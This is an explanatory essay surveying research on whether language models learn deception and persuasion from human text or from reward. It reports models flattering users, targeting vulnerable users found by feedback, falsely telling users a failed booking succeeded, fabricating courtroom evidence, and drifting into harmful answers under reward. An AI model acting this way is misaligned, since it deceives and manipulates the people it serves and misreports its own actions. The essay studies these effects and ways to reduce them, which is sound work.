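The researchers also varied the instructions, using eight approaches to persuasion. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a longer, more personal exchange.

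Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Across the eight approaches, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions. A later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers asked it to provide information, and fewer than 10 with other instructions.

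However, the number of claims explains the effect of instructions better than the effect of reward. The reward model increased the open models' output by only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Unless the claims that the reward model favoured were unusually persuasive, the rest must have come from something else about the chosen replies, such as which facts they used or how they answered the other person.

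### False claims as a by-product

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. A language model with web search, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the later GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the researchers asked for information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the open models. Fine-tuning raised it by about 5 points without making the models more persuasive.

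With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, a conversation contained about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The increase in the Old Bailey experiment was almost the same.

When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it persuaded people no better than the same model given the ordinary request for information. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the reason people changed their minds.

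The difference probably comes from how many true facts each model can use. A model playing an Old Bailey prosecutor has a short list of evidence, and once it has used it all, it can add more only by inventing it. A model arguing about housing or immigration can draw on everything it learned in training, and a true statistic may persuade as well as a false one. Reward for persuasion should therefore encourage fabrication most when a model has no more true facts to use, as when a buyer has no real offer from another shop.

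### A human tactic at unusual volume

Citing facts is an ordinary human way to argue, and the models did it because the researchers asked them to, so they did not have to discover it through training or reward. The quantity is unusual, since few people could produce 25 relevant claims in a short conversation about any of 707 political issues.

The volume of information a model can produce could still change how the tactic works. When a person cites a dozen figures, listeners may reasonably infer that they have studied the subject. A model can produce a dozen figures on either side of almost any question, so the number of figures is much weaker evidence that its position is right. If people make the same inference about a model as they would about a person, it gains credibility without effort. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and people may simply have found the information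 convincing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI changed attitudes more than either laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

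Canvassers can normally use their voice and often their face, but they can use neither in a typed conversation. Typing also favours whoever can write a detailed answer fastest. The comparison therefore shows that AI is better at persuading in text, but not that it uses different tactics. A fairer test of tactics would give canvassers a steady supply of ready-made facts, or limit the AI to the number of claims a canvasser makes. If the gap then closed, the number of claims would explain the AI's advantage.

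The same researchers also studied real donations to charity, where facts may matter less. They asked the people being persuaded to rate their conversation partner on seven possible mechanisms, including emotional activation, anticipated regret and gradually escalating commitments. All of these are familiar from human fundraising. A list drawn up in advance from human techniques could miss a new one, so such ratings are better for detecting reuse than discovery.

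### How human ratings reward flattery

A model can learn flattery from human writing, which contains plenty of it, and from human ratings of answers, which many developers use in training. Researchers call the resulting habit of agreeing with users sycophancy. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that it tends to increase with model size.

The best-known evidence on ratings comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who in 2023 found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that they also analysed existing records of human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. A slight tendency to find agreeable answers better is enough to produce this pattern, even if no rater wants flattery.

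Training on comparisons usually begins with a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward of each answer. Suppose that raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model then learns to score agreement higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the starting model agrees with 20% of users' mistakes and β is 0.1, the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4. The model would then agree with 65% of mistakes. A small bias in the ratings has become a large one in the model.

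*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often left it unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or the two together caused the increase, and it develops a mathematical account. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the starting model's own answers. For a small amount of training, and an answer that either agrees or doesn't, this follows from the same formula:

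change in the share that agree ≈ s(1 − s) · g / β

Here s is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and g is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of the others. With s at 20%, g at 0.2 and β at 1, the share rises by about three points. If s is zero, it stays at zero, and if g is negative, the share falls.

The formula combines a habit of the starting model, s, with a preference of the raters, g. Both come from people, but in different ways. The reward in sycophancy is people's tastes, rather than the rules of a game as in poker, so an agent could become a flatterer by learning what raters like without copying anyone who flatters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) say in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it is still somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from RL and how much from the pretraining data.

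### Flattering only those who reward it

Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from simulated users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model to give more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well except for some bad advice about risky choices.

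Within a few rounds, the model learned to please users in harmful ways. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged people who wanted approval for drug use or violence. In political conversations, it strongly agreed with whatever view the user held. When a booking system failed, it told users their booking had succeeded, which earned good feedback because the users couldn't see the error. In other cases, it tried to talk them out of booking.

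The speed of this change surprised the researchers, because the RL training explored only by random sampling and the best-rewarded behaviour was the opposite of what safety training had taught. They suggest that RL exploited small differences between the starting model's harmless replies. Flattery comes in degrees, so RL could reach extreme flattery in small steps even if the starting model almost never produced it. A false booking confirmation is harder to approach gradually, but the sentence is short and very common, and the model only had to say it when it was untrue.

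In one experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful replies. The model also received notes on each user's history and character, and it learned to behave badly with the 2% and well with nearly everyone else. One example has two versions of a chef who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and his family and told him to assert his dominance.

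In a follow-up experiment where half of the users were vulnerable, similar behaviour could emerge even when the trait that marked them was arbitrary, or when the only clues were subtle differences in their first messages. Human text can't have taught the model which arbitrary trait to look for, so the model must have learned whom to target from the feedback. This weakens the explanation that it drew on human writing about preying on the gullible, although its flattery still resembled things that people write.

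This is some of the clearest evidence for the mixed view because it separates what the model said from when it said it. It also shows that an average can easily hide a tactic. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, no difference remained. A developer comparing the model before and after training would detect the change only by testing it on the users who rewarded flattery.

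The experiment's main weakness is that its users are simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what a model learns from such feedback, not how many people would give it. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn harmful behavior, and that any user can be deceived when they can't see what a program has done. They also cite early evidence from Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that models can learn to mislead human raters.

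When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a private space to reason, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it was distorted to justify whatever the reward favoured. The Old Bailey prosecutors became worse at recognising their own inventions, which may be a related effect. In both experiments, the model could write reliably misleading messages without any sign of planning to mislead.

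### Which stage adds persuasive power

Studies disagree about whether imitation or reward does more to make language models persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on web pages about conspiracy theories, because the original model refused to write persuasive text. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments to make the more persuasive argument in each pair more likely relative to the other.

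The researchers assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these versions, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. The average opinion change on the study's scale was 0.10 for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.18 after fine-tuning on arguments, and 0.19 after preference optimisation. Fine-tuning added 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added a further 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

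Hackenburg and colleagues found almost the reverse. RL has clearly helped models persuade other models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), a model with 3 billion parameters learned through RL to shift another model's opinion on a seven-point scale, without a separate stage of persuasive fine-tuning.

| Study | Listener | Gain from imitation | Gain from reward or preferences |
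|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, open models | People in conversation | 0.26 points out of 100, not distinguishable from chance | 2.32 points out of 100 |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | People reading texts | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.03 standard deviations |
| Cheng and You | A language model, over three rounds | Not tested | From 0.21 to 0.38 on a seven-point scale |
| Wei and colleagues, 4B prosecutor | A stubborn model juror | Not tested on its own | From 0.49 to 0.86 in probability of guilt |

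Much of the disagreement may come from how much new information each training stage could add. Dalmiere and colleagues built their preference pairs from the same collection of arguments they had used for fine-tuning, so the model had little new to learn in the last stage. The model also did not write its own arguments and learn from listeners' reactions, as it would in RL. By contrast, the reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was trained on tens of thousands of measured changes of opinion, and it scored new replies at every turn of the conversation.

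The models also had different starting points. A model just trained on conspiracy pages probably had much to relearn about writing a sound argument. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade, so copying successful conversations may have added little. Dalmiere and colleagues' results also need some caution. Their personalised GPT-4 texts worked no better than neutral ones, whereas a fixed message from GPT-4o moved opinions by roughly seven points in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Dalmiere and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, and they point out that finding no clear gain from preference optimisation doesn't prove that there is none.

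Cheng and You's persuader also improved with two model listeners it hadn't trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But the choice of listener affected its score more than the training did: before any RL, the same persuader scored 0.21 with one listener and 1.34 with another. The most common strategies in their experiments, in both small and large models, were evidence, credibility and the impact of a proposal. They report that RL led the model to include more information, which resembles what worked on people, but they didn't measure how much of it was true.

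Neither of the human studies updated the persuading model's weights based on its listeners' reactions. The two studies that used RL in this way had models as listeners, one of which was instructed to treat the prosecutor's evidence as true. RL with real people as listeners might reward the same flood of facts, or it might find a tactic that never appeared in the reward model's 12 candidate replies.

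## Whether changing the data or the reward removes the tactics

A model that learned to lie from human text should lie less after training on text with less deception, whereas one that learned to lie by playing the game should return to lying as long as lying earns reward. Researchers have changed both the data and the reward, mostly to make models safer, and their results are also evidence about where the tactics come from.

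Whether a tactic returns after retraining is not decisive evidence of where it came from. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on honest negotiations, then rewards it for buying bicycles cheaply. If the model starts inventing rival offers again, it may have rediscovered the tactic or retained it from pretraining. If it doesn't, it may have needed human examples, or the training may have been too short, as in some of the puzzle runs with the key and the hammer.

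Deleting the examples of a tactic from the training data may not remove its source either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing harmful actions from AI-generated records of agents at work did not lower the rate of misaligned behavior in models trained on those records. The proposed explanation is that the remaining records still reflected a disposition of the model that generated them.

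If changing the reward removes a tactic, that is even weaker evidence of where the tactic came from. A penalty for lying should make lies rarer whether the model copied them or found them by trial and error. The most informative experiment would remove examples of the tactic from the training data, leave the reward unchanged, and count how often the tactic reappears.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

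Abdulhai and colleagues tested the reward side with four simulated conversations. A seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents play the 2017 game with books, hats and balls. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

D = (1/n) · (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ(end)| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ(start)|)

where φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the probability that the listener gives to that fact, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. Suppose that a house has no garage and the buyer starts out 50% sure that it has one. If a single message raises this to 90%, the buyer's error grows from 0.5 to 0.9 and D is 0.4. A seller who never mentions the garage leaves the belief where it was and scores zero, so the measure can miss withholding.

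Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

The paper reports that models deceive in about 26% of their messages without being instructed to, and that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deceive at a rate of 43%. The two figures seem to come from different measures, so they aren't good evidence that RLHF makes models more deceptive. The first matches the average share of messages that a judge model labeled deceptive, and the second matches the average belief-misalignment score, which isn't a share of messages. On belief misalignment alone, the six instruction-tuned models averaged about 0.41 and the two untuned ones about 0.43.

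The effect of tuning depended much more on the task. When selling the house, the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.67 and the untuned one 0.20. When giving nutrition advice, the tuned model scored 0.33 and the untuned one 0.52. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that tuned models deceive more where deception helps with the task. That is plausible for the house but hard to establish from four tasks.

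They then trained a smaller Llama model on the house task, with a reward for keeping the buyer's beliefs accurate. The best version scored 0.11, 77.6% below the ordinary instruction-tuned model's 0.49. Its average task reward was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, with wide variation between conversations, though the researchers describe the difference as insignificant. Telling a model to be truthful was much less reliable. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 with that instruction, worse than without it.

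Training on cleaner examples also worked. A model trained without RL to imitate a filtered set of dialogues scored 0.25 and earned a task reward of 0.52. The next step would have been to reward this model for persuasion alone and see whether the deception came back. Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their Old Bailey prosecutors.

### Clean demonstrations, dishonest reward

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent the rise in fabrication with instructions that defined 31 allowed strategies and 11 forbidden ones. They also fine-tuned some prosecutors on 614 sets of arguments in which a judge model had found no forbidden strategy. These arguments came from either the prosecutor's own starting model or GPT-5.4-mini.

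Other runs subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that appeared in a game. The table gives the change in the number of different forbidden strategies per game.

| Intervention | When measured | 4B prosecutor | 8B prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Before RL | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean arguments | Before RL | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean arguments | Before RL | −45.1% | −16.4% |
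| Instructions and penalty | After RL | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's clean arguments and penalty | After RL | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The improvements in the first three rows faded quickly once RL began to reward belief alone, without the penalty. The prosecutors that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved than the others. Judging by their written reasoning, the models could still identify the forbidden strategies, but they kept using them in their arguments.

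The return of the forbidden strategies fits the discovery and reuse views equally well. Fine-tuning on a few hundred clean arguments made misconduct rarer but did not erase what the model had read in pretraining. The KL penalty was also too weak to keep misconduct at its lower starting rate, so the clean arguments could do little more than delay the strategies' return.

The penalty lasted better because it changed what RL rewarded, but it made the prosecutors less persuasive. With instructions and the penalty, RL increased the shift in the juror's belief by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger, compared with about 76% and 132% with the ordinary instructions and no penalty.

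Adding GPT-5.4-mini's arguments as demonstrations raised the gains under the penalty to 31.0% and 48.5% and reduced misconduct. A penalty can remove the incentive to lie, but it doesn't give the model a good honest argument. The demonstrations provided such arguments, which RL could then reinforce. The models' own clean arguments gave little lasting benefit, probably because RL could already sample similar ones. Combining the penalty with GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations produced a balance between persuasion and misconduct comparable to GPT-5.4-mini's and GPT-5.5's. Similar patterns appeared with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor and with a different model as the juror.

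The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. One reason may be that it counted each forbidden strategy only once per game. A prosecutor that cut its fabrications from six to one would receive the same penalty, and one that had already invented a witness could invent a confession without any further penalty. Penalizing every false claim would fix this, although the model might then learn to write false claims that the judge misses.

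Training the prosecutors to recognise fabrications hardly changed how many forbidden strategies they used. The training examples included paraphrased evidence and evidence with one detail altered, so the model couldn't spot fabrications by length or style. But the reward still depended on belief, and better recognition does little to reduce false claims while they still earn reward.

Together, the courtroom results support the mixed view. The demonstrations affected which honest arguments the prosecutors could make, and the reward determined whether they kept using dishonest ones.

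### Changing what a model reads

Demonstrations come late in training, after the model has already been trained on many human lies. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the data in the first stage instead, training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9% of the pretraining data to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

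The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios about deception, flattery, power-seeking and similar behavior. The scenarios came in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in only one of them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
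| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training data can therefore affect a model's answers about how an AI would act, and adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. Much of the difference remained after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that cleaner data produces better behavior.

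Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI but kept text about human swindlers, salesmen and poker players. This is the main limitation of their study as evidence about where bargaining tactics come from. They also trained each model only once and used no RL after pretraining.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini on some of the same synthetic documents, then added RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. After the RL, the documents still made a difference on the multiple-choice questions. But on more realistic tests, including conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception from ChatGPT, models trained on documents about good AI behaved much like those trained on documents about bad AI. This suggests that such documents have a fairly shallow effect. However, the RL did not reward deception, so the experiment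 can't show whether deception would return if it were rewarded.

Other researchers have rewarded models for behavior that earlier training discouraged. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) used documents, examples and RL to train the language model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, whose rules included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the constitution. After 120 steps, both models gave harmful answers at about the same rate.

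A version trained without the rule against harm learned the behavior about as slowly, so the rule doesn't explain the delay. The constitution had more effect on how the model reasoned. The constitution-trained model first argued that its rules didn't apply in 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without the constitution. On a separate test of lying, the constitution-trained models barely got worse, while the model without the constitution did get worse.

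Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between a model's statements and what it learns. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on coding tests as a useful way to find flaws, and then rewarded it for cheating. They hoped that giving the model a favorable view of cheating would keep it from becoming misaligned in other ways. The model described cheating favorably, but after RL it was more misaligned than a model that had cheated without being trained on the documents.

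Documents can still have a strong effect when later training doesn't oppose them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had been trained on first. Reward can have broad effects too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behavior well beyond the training domains.

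### The missing test

None of these data studies measured bargaining or persuasion. The most direct test of the reuse view would be to remove human deceit from the pretraining data and then reward the model for profit, but no published study appears to have done this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests filters for dangerous knowledge and mentions filtering for misalignment only as a separate direction.

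The full experiment would be difficult because lies appear throughout novels, court reports, history and news, and a filter that removed them all would also remove much of what a model needs to understand a negotiation. If a model trained on the filtered text bargained honestly, it might do so only because it was bad at bargaining. A fair comparison would need a second model, trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed instead.

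Researchers could run a cheaper test in an artificial setting by generating millions of simple bargaining dialogues in which every claim about a rival offer is true, and training a small buyer model on them from scratch. A seller model trained on the same dialogues would treat claimed offers as real, because every claimed offer in its data was real. The researchers could then use RL to reward the buyer for low prices. If it began to regularly claim offers it didn't have, it would have learned to lie without a human example, probably by building on false claims it had occasionally made by mistake. The researchers would need to measure how often it made those mistakes before RL, and then train it long enough for the rare ones that lowered the price to affect its behavior.

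### An agent with nothing but numbers

Whether a designer can limit an agent's tactics by choosing the game and reward depends on what the agent can say and what it has already learned.

Limiting an agent trained from scratch to sending bids prevents it from mentioning a rival shop, flattering the seller or promising more customers. But the agent can still open low, hold out or refuse a fair offer, and Chang's agents learned threats using numerical offers alone.

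In simple games the designer can even calculate how far bids will depart from the truth. The game in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the prices allow it, is a repeated version of one that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983. Suppose there is one round, and that the buyer's limit v and the seller's limit c are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. One equilibrium is

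buyer's bid = ⅔v + 1/12

seller's asking price = ⅔c + ¼

In one equilibrium, a buyer willing to pay 0.9 bids about 0.68, and a seller willing to accept 0.3 asks for 0.45. Neither needs human data to learn this, because understating or overstating one's limit follows from the rules, as the right amount of bluffing does in poker. But the game has other equilibria, and RL may settle on one of those or fail to reach any equilibrium.

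The designer could remove the incentive by fixing the price in advance and letting each side accept or refuse. At a fixed price of $150, a buyer whose limit is $200 gains nothing by pretending it is $160. But a buyer with a limit of $140 and a seller with a limit of $100 will miss a deal that would have helped both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when both sides have private limits and can walk away, no set of rules can in general guarantee both honest reports and every worthwhile trade.

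### The same agent with a text channel

An agent that starts from scratch has no language to lie in, even if it is given a text channel. If it trains against another selfish agent that also starts from scratch, the theory of cheap talk and Cao and colleagues' experiments both suggest that their messages will stay meaningless. The designer can therefore expect few verbal lies, but can't rule them out. If both agents lose when talks fail, they have some reason to develop a shared code, which either could later use to lie.

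Limiting the length of messages doesn't solve this, because an agent can make a false claim with a single symbol that has come to mean "I have another offer." The designer can test whether the channel matters by replacing the messages with random ones after training. If prices and deals stay the same, the messages, deceptive or not, had no effect on them. If prices or deals change, the symbols carry information, but the designer may find them hard to interpret.

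The guarantee depends heavily on the partner. An agent that negotiates with people or a language model might learn which English words lower the price without knowing what they mean, like the agent with ten buttons. A designer who wants to keep human tactics out has to control the partner's training as well as the agent's.

### A pretrained model in the same game

Pretraining gives a language model both the language and the tactics. The five finished models in *Used Car Salesbots?* were already fairly dishonest in this kind of game, and *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports deception rates above 84% among language models that were bidding for work and had not been told to deceive. Allowing GPT-5 to deceive made its messages more deceptive but didn't win it more bids.

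The model didn't learn its tactics from the rules, so the designer can't rely on the rules to exclude any verbal tactic here. The equilibrium for bids is also a poor guide, because in theory the better-informed side should take most of the gains, and with these models it didn't. Leaving lies out of the reward doesn't keep the model honest. A filter on wording would miss offers that become more extreme while the language stays bland.

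The designer can still limit the damage. A rule that cancels any deal beyond either side's limit would have prevented the losses that the profit-trained seller caused its buyers, whatever the seller said. The environment can also check some statements against its records. These include the buyer's budget, so it can catch a false "I can go no higher", but it can't check a claim about a shop across town. Filters like CICERO's have the same weakness, because they can only compare a message with information the system has.

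The strictest option is to replace free text with a form. Abdulhai and colleagues describe each message as a set of facts that the speaker can state truthfully, state falsely or omit, so five facts about a house allow 3⁵ = 243 possible messages. If the environment rejects every false entry, 2⁵ = 32 remain, including a blank form, and the seller cannot lie on the form, whatever sales tactics its pretraining data contained. It can still omit the fact that the house has no garage. A buyer who knows that false entries are impossible should treat that omission as bad news, but a more trusting buyer may not notice it.
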